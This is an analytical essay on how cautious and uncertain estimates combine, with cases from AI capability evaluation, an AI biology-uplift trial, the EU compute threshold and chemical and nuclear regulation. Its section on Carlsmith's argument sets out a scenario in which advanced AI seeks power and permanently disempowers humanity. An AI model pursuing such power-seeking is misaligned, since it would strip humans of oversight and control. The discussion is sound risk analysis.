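The range that METR publishes with each horizon accounts for few of these problems. METR repeatedly draws a random sample from its own tasks, recalculates the horizon each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This is how it got the wide range for Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimated horizon was just under five hours. The METR author writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

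The range shows how much the result depends on which tasks happened to be in the suite. It does not allow for uncertainty about the human times, which would widen it by 14% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in the same direction. The range also leaves out the gains that better elicitation might bring, so a company can't use its top value of about 20 hours as an upper bound on what Opus 4.5 could do.

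The range also grows when a model can do nearly everything in the suite. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12, even though METR (2026) had just increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The trend is much more certain than any single horizon, because an error that affects all models equally does not change the growth rate. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

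### What the biology trial left open

Testing people who use a model gets closer to the harm that worries a regulator than testing the model alone. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with the leading AI models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus.

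The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant; chance alone could easily have produced it.

The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result does not show that AI had no effect, because the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. The next table applies several readings of the trial to 1,000 novices, of whom 66 would succeed without AI.

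| Reading of the trial | Ratio of completion rates | Change in completions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the interval | 0.24 | 50 fewer |
| Rates as observed | 0.79 | 14 fewer |
| "No effect" | 1.00 | None |
| Estimate using results from all five tasks | 1.32 | 21 more |
| Upper end of the interval | 2.62 | 107 more |

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI doubled the odds of finishing, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance was 73%.

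Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the low completion rates. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

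The top of that range is a soft upper bound, and Hong and colleagues say it probably excludes average effects larger than 2.6-fold. This bound is a much better basis for a decision than "no significant difference", but the result applies to mid-2025 models used by novices with four hours of training in how to use them. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", or of what people could do with newer models and better tools. The trial also made some things easier than they would be outside it by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and materials.

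Expert judgement would not have filled the gap in the evidence. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that AI would more than double the completion rate, from 12% to 27%. Both figures were too high. Overestimating is the cautious error for someone worried about misuse, but Cotra's forecasts of software ability were too low.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws classify models by training compute, a number that is available before anyone tests the model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* explains that developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or reasonably foreseeing that they will.

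The EU kept the threshold when it amended the Act in July 2026. The amendments postponed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but National Law Review reports that the duties for the largest general-purpose models continue as planned. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, confirms that they rolled back nothing already in force.

Training compute is a reasonable first filter because a developer can estimate it in advance and it does not depend on anyone's skill at elicitation. A rough threshold is good enough for deciding which models to examine first. A model that crosses the threshold is not banned, but its developer takes on extra duties, such as testing the model and reducing its risks. The developer can also argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

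The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is a poor measure of danger, partly because algorithms improve. Bertuzzi (2026) notes that it reflects the technology of late 2023. If algorithms have since become three times as efficient each year, the rate in the corrected compute forecasts, a developer in late 2026 can get the same result with a twenty-seventh of the computing, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold also ignores how much computing people use when they run the model, which made a large difference in the UK experiment. A model below the threshold may therefore be as capable as the models that lawmakers had in mind, and anyone who assumes it is safe because it falls below the threshold is treating a filter as an upper bound on danger.

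A model above the threshold is not necessarily dangerous either. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months. Bertuzzi also reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would again cover only the few largest models, but it would exempt some models more capable than any that existed when lawmakers chose 10²⁵ from the extra duties.

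## What happens when cautious assumptions are multiplied

Someone estimating how many deaths a released model could cause might multiply the number of people who try to misuse it, the share who succeed, and the deaths from each success. All three are uncertain, so a careful analyst may choose a high value for each. Each value can look reasonable by itself, but the product can be far more extreme than any of them.

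Nichols and Zeckhauser give the simplest case. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and an assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate is 32 (2⁵) times the expected risk. They also describe an analysis of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid. The analysts considered only two values for each of three factors, such as whether to convert doses from animals to people by weight or by surface area. Their highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, so each choice changed the result by a factor of about 33 on average. Nobody could tell which combination was right, but the standard procedure was to use the highest value at every step.

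Low inputs compound in the same way. Three cautious inputs together made Shulman and Thornley's benefit-cost ratio about 12 times lower.

### Five 95th percentiles

Assessors often set an input at a high percentile instead of at a multiple of its expected value. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, points out that if several independent inputs are set at the same upper percentile, their product falls at a higher one, and that the gap depends on the number of inputs. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* criticizes the EPA's rules for cleaning up toxic waste sites for this compounding.

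The gap is easy to calculate for lognormal quantities, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. The product of independent lognormal quantities is also lognormal, and the variances of the logarithms add up, as QuantEcon's *Fault Tree Uncertainties*, an online lecture, explains. Suppose that *n* factors all have the same spread, σ, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. Setting every factor there raises the logarithm of the product by *n* × 1.645σ, but the standard deviation of that logarithm is only √*n* × σ. The product is therefore

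1.645 × *n*/√*n* = 1.645√*n*

standard deviations above the middle.

| Number of factors at their 95th percentile | Standard deviations above the middle | Chance that the true product is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 3.68 | 1 in 8,500 |
| 10 | 5.20 | 1 in 10 million |

With five factors, the product is at about the 99.99th percentile. An analyst who wanted the product at its 95th percentile would have to set each factor at about its 77th.

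This exaggerates the risk more when the factors have a wider spread. If each factor's 95th percentile is three times its median, multiplying the five 95th percentiles gives 3⁵, or 243, times the median risk. The true 95th percentile of the product is about 12 times the median, and the expected value is about 3 times the median.

### When the factors move together

These figures assume the factors are independent, but factors often share a cause. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) gives the example of two parts of a nuclear plant that both lack a washer because the same new worker assembled them. If the logarithms of every pair of factors have a correlation of ρ, the cautious estimate is 1.645√(*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)) standard deviations above the median. The table continues the example of five factors, so the cautious estimate is always 243 times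 the median.

| Correlation | Percentile of the cautious estimate | Expected value, as a multiple of the median | Cautious estimate divided by expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99th | 3 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 98th | 28 | 9 |
| 1 | 95th | 264 | 0.9 |

Correlation makes it more likely that all the factors are high at once. This makes the cautious estimate less extreme, and it raises the expected value because the high values multiply each other. With perfect correlation, the cautious estimate is slightly below the expected value.

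The exaggeration is worse when the assumed quantities are negatively correlated. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that people may buy bottled water when their well is contaminated. If they do, heavy contamination tends to coincide with low exposure, and an assessor who assumes both are high describes a combination that seldom occurs.

### When the extreme figure is too low

Adam Finkel, a risk analyst at the research institute Resources for the Future, defended cautious estimates in 1989. He accepted that if five estimates each have a 5% chance of being too low, their product is much less likely to be too low. But he thought critics who considered only this were confusing probability with magnitude, because the rare high values can be enormous. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon (a radioactive gas) was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about a fifth of the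 homes were above that level.

The expected value of a lognormal quantity is its median times e^(σ²/2), according to QuantEcon, and its 95th percentile is the median times e^(1.645σ). The expected value exceeds the 95th percentile when σ is above 3.29, meaning that one standard deviation is a factor of more than about 27 in either direction. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to the National Research Council's report, works through two smaller spreads. If one standard deviation is a factor of 10, the expected value is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile is 19 times the median. If it is a factor of 25, the expected value and the 95th percentile are almost the same.

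The appendix uses this to answer the charge of "cascading conservatism". If each input's 95th percentile is below its expected value, every extra input makes the product less cautious relative to the expected value. With σ at 4, for example, each 95th percentile is about a quarter of the expected value. The product of five such percentiles is about 1/1,200 of the expected risk, even though the true risk has only a 1 in 8,500 chance of exceeding that product.

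Such cases need a very wide spread. When σ is 3.29, the middle 95% of values runs from about 1/630 of the median to 630 times it. The expected value also depends on outcomes that nobody can check. When σ is 4, half of a single factor's expected value comes from outcomes with a total probability of about 1 in 30,000, and some of them may be physically impossible. The National Research Council therefore suggests removing impossible values from a distribution.

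A probability can't be above 1, so an input of 40% can be too low by a factor of at most 2.5. Skewness can therefore matter a lot for death tolls and very small probabilities, but much less for an argument built from moderate probabilities.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known argument of that kind about AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Carlsmith wrote at Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky later cited it in the dispute over funding. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems with three properties would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion, they make plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would involve. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

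| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
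| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported the result as about 5%. By May 2022 his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

He presented the six inputs as his "best guesses", but he called the resulting 5% a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added "a percentage point or two" for such cases, so his best guess in 2021 was 6 or 7%. He also left out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so if his inputs are right, 5% is a lower bound on the total existential risk from AI by 2070.

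Readers have repeated the figure both as a lower bound and as an estimate. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher at MIRI, agreed with what he took to be Carlsmith's conclusion, "at least a 5% chance". A summary on the EA Forum, *power seeking ai and existential risk*, gives "roughly 5%". The confusion does little harm here because the gap between 5% and 7% is small compared with Carlsmith's other uncertainties. His answer ranged from about 1% with low values for all the premises to about 40% with high ones. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

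### Whether many steps drive the answer down

Soares thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low, and partly blamed the number of steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of around one half, whatever the subject. Six steps then give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, with Carlsmith's 5% in between. Soares calls this the "multi-stage fallacy". His example is the forecaster Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win.

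Soares also tested himself. His probabilities multiplied to 77% for a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument and 69% for the six-step version. He thinks both figures are too low.

Multiplying probabilities gives an exact result if each one correctly takes the earlier steps into account, however closely the steps are related. The result is too low when people do not raise the later probabilities enough. Suppose there is an even chance that AI developers are careless. If they are, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if they are careful, each has a 20% chance. At the start, each step has a 55% chance. But once the first has happened, the developers are probably careless, so the chance of the second rises to 77%, and after the second, the chance of the third rises to 87%. The correct product is 37%, but someone who uses 55% every time gets 17%. Sebo and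 Long's estimate of a 0.1% chance of AI consciousness has the same weakness. If their ten conditions tend to be obstacles together or not at all, the correct product is higher.

In his replies, which appear alongside the Soares review, Carlsmith answers that some arguments do need many steps. His example is a prediction that you will be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, just after you win the lottery. He thinks the skill is in dividing an argument where the real uncertainties lie and making any shared cause a separate premise. In his view, the case for AI catastrophe needs about three separate claims, namely that advanced AI arrives, that aligning it is hard, and that people fail to align it.

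His report includes a three-premise version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, whose product is also about 5%. If the number of steps had determined his answer, the shorter version should have given a higher one. But this is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter because, as he admits, he was already used to thinking in six premises when he wrote it. A better test would give the two versions to separate groups who had seen neither.

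Carlsmith conceded that he was considering raising his probability for the fifth premise, because a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage may be much more likely to lose control of it altogether. Raising that probability from 40% to 80% would double the overall estimate to about 10%.

Soares also pointed out that survival can be divided into steps. It might require at least 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three, just as a catastrophe might happen without every step in his own argument, which is why his 5% is a lower bound. Together, the two calculations show only that the chance of catastrophe is between 5% and 77.5%. Which end of that range a reader remembers depends largely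 on which outcome was divided into steps.

### Inputs that lean in different directions

Carlsmith's 5% is a lower bound only if his inputs are not too high. Leaving out some routes to catastrophe makes the estimate too low, and the number of steps may do the same. But he also warns that he talks about AI mostly with people who worry about it, which could have made his inputs too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 5% can't safely be treated as either a lower or an upper bound.

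When a product mixes high and low inputs, counting the cautious ones doesn't show whether the result is high or low. Suppose one factor is well understood, with a 95th percentile of twice its median, and another is poorly understood, with a 95th percentile of 20 times its median. An analyst who sets the first at its 95th percentile and the second at its 5th gets a tenth of the median product, which is at about the 11th percentile. Swapping the two choices gives ten times the median, at about the 89th percentile, although the analyst has still made one high choice and one low one.

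To get a bound, an analyst has to choose every input so that any error moves the result in the same direction. Shulman and Thornley did this in their first calculation, whereas Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives combined inputs that err in opposite directions.

### Replacing single values with distributions

An analyst can carry the whole range of possible values for each input through the multiplication instead of choosing a single value. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows that this can change a conclusion even when none of the single values is biased. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why people see no sign of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. Estimates of how many civilisations there should be usually multiply seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins.

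"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a simplified example in which the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star is the product of nine independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

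Both calculations give an average of 100 civilisations. But half of the random draws imply fewer than about nine, and some imply far fewer than one. The single values therefore give the correct average but greatly underestimate the probability that the galaxy is empty.

In the full model, the average number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is 27 million, the median is 0.32, and there is a 52% chance that the expected number is below one. Most of the uncertainty concerns how easily life begins, for which Sandberg and colleagues use a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They chose that width by judgement, but argue that a larger one would be defensible and would strengthen their conclusion. When they instead drew each factor from other researchers' published estimates, the chance that the expected number is below one was still 30%. They treat the factors as independent, but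 found that two plausible sources of correlation had only a modest effect.

Using distributions would change Carlsmith's estimate less. The probability of a single catastrophe is already an average over everything the forecaster is unsure of, so if the errors in his six inputs are independent, the estimate stays at about 5%. If someone who underestimates the probability of one premise tends to underestimate the others, the average is higher. Carlsmith tried drawing his inputs from ranges, which narrowed the spread of 1% to 40% a little, but he noted that this missed some correlations.

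Whether a decision needs the whole distribution depends on what is being decided. Suppose the 100 billion stars in the simplified example were 100 billion uses of an AI model, each with the same uncertain chance of a serious failure. An insurer who pays for every failure needs the average number of failures, which is 100. A regulator who wants to know whether there will be any failures needs the distribution, which gives a 79% chance of at least one. Using single values instead makes a failure look certain.

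## How cancer, radiation and nuclear regulators handled cautious estimates

American regulators of cancer-causing chemicals have argued about cautious estimates since at least the 1980s. Scientists at the EPA estimated the cancer risk from each chemical and deliberately erred high at most steps. Officials then had to weigh these high estimates against the cost of a rule, although that comparison called for a best estimate of what the rule would achieve.

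### The plausible upper bound

The EPA's scientists estimated how much of a chemical escaped, how much of it people took in, and how much cancer each unit caused. Nichols and Zeckhauser list the cautious choices the scientists made in these estimates.

| Step | Cautious choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Assume that a new dye stays in use for 40 years | More than three times the average life of such dyes |
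| Exposure to benzene near certain plants | Use weather data from Pittsburgh, where pollution often stays near the ground | Over 50% too high on average, according to the industry |
| Fitting a curve to animal data | Use the upper 95% confidence limit instead of the best fit | Usually two or three times higher |
| Converting animal doses to human ones | Scale by surface area instead of weight | About 13 times higher for mice and 6 times for rats |
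| Going from high doses to low ones | Assume that risk is proportional to dose | Often hundreds or thousands of times higher than other models give |

EPA called the result of its standard method a "plausible upper bound", meaning that the true risk was almost certainly no higher. Its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (1986) stated that the method did not necessarily give a realistic prediction and that the true risk might be as low as zero. The agency told its staff to state the whole range, and called it "critical" that the numbers not be presented alone.

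In practice, the agency's senior officials usually saw only the upper bound. One reason is that the agency had no established procedure for making a best estimate, as it admitted in the guidelines. Officials comparing a rule's benefits with its costs therefore had only one number to use. The guidelines also required a code after each number, as in "2 × 10⁻⁴ [B2]". The code showed how strong the evidence was that the chemical causes cancer in people, but not that 2 × 10⁻⁴ was an upper bound.

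Most officials knew that the figures were meant as upper bounds. According to Nichols and Zeckhauser, far fewer realised how many upward adjustments went into them, or how large the adjustments became when multiplied together.

Belzer (2012) gives a less flattering explanation in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*. Belzer, a former OMB economist, wrote the paper for the Mercatus Center, which promotes market-oriented policy. He argues that risk assessors tend to think overestimating a risk does little harm and underestimating it does a lot. He says many agency heads are happy to leave the choice to the scientists because it spares them a controversy. The EPA issued new cancer guidelines in 2005, but Belzer reports that its default assumptions were still meant to ensure that nobody "knowingly underestimated or grossly overestimated" a risk, which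 allows moderate overestimates but no deliberate underestimates.

### Uneven caution

When estimates exaggerate one chemical's risk more than another's, the safer chemical can look more dangerous, as with substances A and B in the earlier example. Nichols and Zeckhauser give several reasons to expect such uneven exaggeration.

The agency gave most weight to the most sensitive animals tested, so a further test could raise the estimate but not lower it. Suppose that each test is as likely to be too low as too high, and that one standard deviation is a factor of three. A single test would typically be about right, but the highest of two would typically be 1.9 times too high, the highest of five 3.6 times, and the highest of ten 5.4 times. A chemical that many laboratories have studied will therefore tend to look worse than an equally harmful one that few have studied.

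Cautious estimates also distort comparisons between risks, because some risks are much more uncertain than others. In the debate over car air bags, people considered a twofold difference between estimates of lives saved very large, because they had good counts of road deaths. Estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. An agency that always uses the top of the range will therefore exaggerate the risk from carcinogens far more than the risk from car crashes, and will skew its spending toward the most uncertain risks.

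New products also fare worse than old ones under cautious estimates. Nobody knows how widely people will use a product that is not yet on sale, which leaves more room for high assumptions. The risks of the older product it would replace may go unassessed.

The dispute over leaded petrol, described earlier, set a cautiously low estimate against a cautiously high one.

| | Lead | Benzene |
|---|---|---|
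| How far below well-established harmful levels the analysis went | Not below the official danger level, although damage at about half the accepted level was in dispute | More than 1,000 times lower |
| Whom the analysts counted | For heart disease, only white men aged 40 to 59 | The whole US population, based on studies of working-age men |
| Result | 150,000 fewer children with potentially hazardous blood lead, and possibly 5,000 fewer deaths a year among middle-aged men | Fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations |

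People who accepted the same model and data disagreed even about the benzene figure. Two EPA analysts thought the agency's risk estimate was four times too high, and a physician working for the industry thought it was ten times too high.

The estimated deaths from lead outnumbered the benzene cases by more than a thousand to one, so the agency's inconsistent methods did not come close to reversing the ranking, despite Nichols and Zeckhauser's fears for the lead rule. The case is good evidence of the inconsistency but weak evidence that it changed decisions.

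For broader evidence, they cite a review by John Morrall, which found that rules against cancer risks tended to cost much more per life saved than safety rules did. That fits their account, but the laws could also explain the difference. For example, the Delaney clause on food additives led to a demand for zero risk, and a better estimate of a small risk would not have changed that.

### Separating the estimate from the caution

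Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted scientists to assess the risk and officials to decide how much to spend on avoiding it, a division the EPA already endorsed in principle. Under their proposal, scientists would report several estimates with the probability that each is correct, and officials would use the expected value, which was 1.9 cases per 100,000 in the earlier example.

Critics of the agency had often asked only for a range of estimates. Nichols and Zeckhauser thought a range was a good first step but not enough, because an official given estimates that differ by a factor of hundreds, with no probabilities attached, has to settle a scientific question to choose between them.

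Some people defended high estimates because cancer is a particularly bad way to die. Nichols and Zeckhauser answered that officials could give a cancer death more weight than other deaths without changing the estimated number of cancers. They also doubted that the extra weight was justified, since a 20-year-old might prefer to avoid a fatal car crash, which would take many more years of life than a cancer death would. Stating the weight openly lets people debate it, which is harder to do when the same judgement is built into an inflated estimate that looks like a scientific finding.

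They also thought officials who knew the estimates were exaggerated would discount them informally. Each official might apply a different discount, which would make policy even less consistent.

They regarded full use of expected values as a long-term goal but thought some changes could be made immediately. Better ways of fitting the animal data could halve the overestimate, and realistic assumptions about where people spend their time could roughly halve it again.

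### Finkel's defence

Finkel granted the critics' main objection, that cautious estimates can distort comparisons between risks. For example, an analyst may calculate a risk of 1 in 10,000 for an imaginary person living at one factory's fence, and 1 in 100,000 for a real neighbour of another factory. The first factory then looks worse, although its estimate is less believable. But Finkel thought the critics overstated how inaccurate the methods were.

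He pointed first to human data. For about two dozen substances, including cigarette smoke and vinyl chloride, scientists had reasonably reliable figures for both animals and people. One research group found that the cautious animal-based estimates agreed fairly well, on average, with the cancer rates seen in people. Researchers at Harvard found that assuming risk was proportional to dose was not overly cautious on average, and that for many chemicals the best-fitting curve was steeper at low doses than at high ones. Other studies showed that models of how pollution spreads often underestimated pollution levels.

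Most of the large factors in the table of cautious choices compare one model with another, and a model that estimates a risk a thousand times lower is not necessarily more accurate.

The match with human data has limits. Scientists usually get good human data on a substance when it has made enough people ill for the effect to stand out, so the two dozen probably include unusually potent carcinogens. That would make the animal-based estimates look less exaggerated than they are for ordinary chemicals. Finkel notes a bias in the other direction, though, since many of the human studies followed small groups of relatively healthy workers. Estimates that match human data on average can also be far off for individual chemicals, and those errors distort rankings.

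Finkel also argued that the assessments left out some risks. Assessors commonly ignored the chemicals that evaporate from hot water and that people inhale while showering. They also assumed that humans respond as uniformly as inbred laboratory rats, though some people are probably much more susceptible than others. High assumptions elsewhere may or may not make up for these omissions, because nobody set their size to match.

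He also defended using the upper confidence limit. If 5 rats out of 50 develop tumours, the best estimate of the chance is 10%. But if the true chance were 20%, the same experiment would still produce five or fewer tumours about one time in twenty. He thought such a small experiment was weak evidence against the 20% figure, so using 20% was a different kind of caution from assuming that someone lives at the factory fence.

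His most general argument is that a best estimate also involves a value judgement. Anyone who reports a single number has struck some balance between the harm of overestimating and the harm of underestimating. An agency that replaces its upper bounds with central estimates changes that balance, possibly without disclosing the change.

For example, the EPA lowered its official estimate of the potency of the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of 9. Researchers at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences then worked out a probability distribution for the potency. They found that an agency wanting a 95th percentile might well have raised the old estimate by a factor of 1.5. By their analysis, the old estimate was too low to be an upper bound, and the 95th percentile was 13.5 times the new estimate.

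This argument is strongest when the agency is setting a limit to protect individuals, because it then has to decide how sure it wants to be. It is weaker when the agency is counting the cancers a rule would prevent, because expected values add up to the expected total and so are a less arbitrary choice. Finkel adds, correctly, that people will misrank uncertain risks even if they consistently use best estimates, but upper bounds add a further error that depends on how uncertain each risk is.

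He proposed that scientists report every possible value of the risk with its likelihood, instead of looking for a single number. Officials could then choose openly how cautious to be in each decision. He admitted that such analyses are expensive, hard to explain and open to manipulation by interested parties, and that they reveal how little the experts know. Nichols and Zeckhauser also wanted scientists to supply probabilities, so the two sides disagreed much less about what scientists should report than about how officials should use it.

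### Safe levels used to count benefits

Belzer explains that for most health risks other than cancer, agencies produce safety assessments. These give a dose that people can take without harm, but do not estimate how many people will fall ill. Assessors start with the highest dose at which laboratory animals showed no adverse effect, or the lowest dose at which they did. They divide it by up to five safety factors, each normally 10 and sometimes 3, to allow for differences between animals and people, unusually sensitive people, short experiments, missing studies, and the use of a harmful dose as the starting point. The combined factor is most often 100. The EPA calls the resulting dose a reference dose.

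An analyst can't calculate the benefits of a rule from this safe level, because it doesn't include any relationship between dose and illness. Suppose that animals show no harm at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, and that assessors divide by 100 to get a safe level of 0.1. A rule would cut the intake of a million people from 0.2 to 0.1. Before the rule, all of them are above the safe level, but their intake is only a fiftieth of the dose that left the animals unharmed, so the rule might not prevent any illnesses.

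Some safe levels are even less suited to estimating how many people are harmed. Belzer notes that the EPA based its reference dose for perchlorate, a drinking water contaminant, on reduced iodide uptake, which is not harmful in itself but can precede a harmful effect. The agency described this as the more protective approach. It is a reasonable way to choose a limit, but people exposed above that limit may not be ill.

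Economists also use upper-bound cancer estimates as best estimates when they value a rule. Agencies produce these estimates by multiplying an upper bound on the risk per unit of exposure by cautious assumptions about exposure. They typically assume that an adult weighs 70 kilograms and drinks 2 litres of water a day. Belzer cites averages of 75 to 86 kilograms and about 1.04 litres, so the assumed dose per kilogram is more than twice the true average. Assuming that people spend all day outdoors overstates their exposure to outdoor air about fivefold.

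But whether one of his examples is an overestimate depends on the purpose of the calculation. Many assessments assume that people live at the same address for 70 years, when the average stay is 12. This greatly overstates a typical resident's risk, but it need not overstate the total number of cancers, because when one family leaves, another usually moves in and breathes the same air. If risk is proportional to dose, spreading the exposure over more people leaves the expected total unchanged. An assumption that is too high for an individual's risk can therefore be about right for counting benefits.

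### Circular A-4

Circular A-4 is OMB's general guidance on regulatory analysis. Agencies had used the 2003 version for 20 years when OMB proposed a revision in April 2023 (Hay and Xie, 2023, *Circular A-4*). According to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (Dudley, 2025), the long-standing guidance is that agencies should present expected values as their central estimates of benefits and costs, along with ranges that reflect the uncertainty. Dudley formerly ran the OMB office that reviews regulations.

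An upper bound on cancer risk doesn't meet that standard. OMB acknowledged the mismatch in a footnote to the 2023 draft, warning that "bounding exercises unaccompanied by central estimates" would probably make benefits look too large, but Dudley thought a footnote was not enough.

OMB's draft also changed the central number by asking agencies to use certainty equivalents, which account for people's aversion to risk. A certainty equivalent is the certain gain or loss that a person regards as no better or worse than a gamble. A homeowner who would pay at most $200 to avoid a risk with an expected loss of $100 has a certainty equivalent of a $200 loss. Agencies that wanted to use expected values instead would have had to justify them.

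Dudley objected that regulations affect large populations, so they should be judged by their average outcome. This is a good argument for scattered cases of cancer, where bad luck for some people balances good luck for others, but a much weaker one for an event that would kill most people at once. In either case, the 2023 draft put caution into the value of an outcome, where Nichols and Zeckhauser thought it belonged, and not into the probability.

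OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced the 2003 version that November, and Dudley reports that the final text was largely the same as the draft. The White House ordered the withdrawal of the 2023 version in early 2025, and OMB returned to the 2003 version that February. The lower discount rate that DannyBressler had used against Shulman and Thornley's 7% thus lost its official support, since the 2003 version recommends rates of 3% and 7%. Cordes (2026), one of the draft's eight peer reviewers, still argues for an update, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

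### Radiation and reactors

Radiation experts usually assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, regards this as a prudent basis for setting limits. But its 2007 recommendations warned against using the assumption to calculate cancer deaths from trivial doses to very large populations.

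The commission's figure for the risk of fatal cancer is about 5% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. If a billion people each receive a millionth of a sievert, which is a few hours of natural background radiation, the total dose is 1,000 sieverts. The calculation then gives 50 deaths, though nobody could detect them and there may not be any.

The warning makes sense as a guard against headlines announcing 50 deaths. It goes too far as a rule for decisions, because refusing to calculate a number can amount to using zero. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that risk stays proportional to dose at such doses, and is otherwise zero, should expect 25 deaths. Bostrom multiplies a tiny cut in extinction risk by 10¹⁶ future lives, a calculation that has the same form and raises the same difficulty.

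Nuclear regulators found a different solution. In 1974 the American authorities required reactor owners to show that the metal casing around the fuel would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) if a pipe broke and the cooling water escaped. The owners had to use models with prescribed pessimistic assumptions, including 20% more heat from the fuel after shutdown than the standard figure.

In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to accept realistic models as well. A reactor owner who uses one has to estimate its uncertainty and show a high probability that the temperature will stay within the limit. Under the commission's guidance, 95% is high enough. Suppose a realistic model predicts 1,600°F, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200°F. The 95th percentile is about 1,930°F, which is within the limit, so the reactor passes.

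The commission let owners keep using the older models. The realistic method keeps the caution but applies it once, at the end, where everyone can see how much there is. Without that caution, owners would compare the best estimate alone with the limit, which would allow a reactor with an even chance of overheating. Finkel proposed a similar approach for chemicals, with the caution applied openly at the end.

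### Where the comparison with AI stops

All these regulators had measurements to draw on. Cancer assessors had data on animals and workers exposed to high doses, and could compare the two for about two dozen substances. Radiation experts had decades of records on atomic bomb survivors. Reactor engineers could heat imitation fuel rods, cut off the water and record the temperature, which showed them how large their models' errors were.

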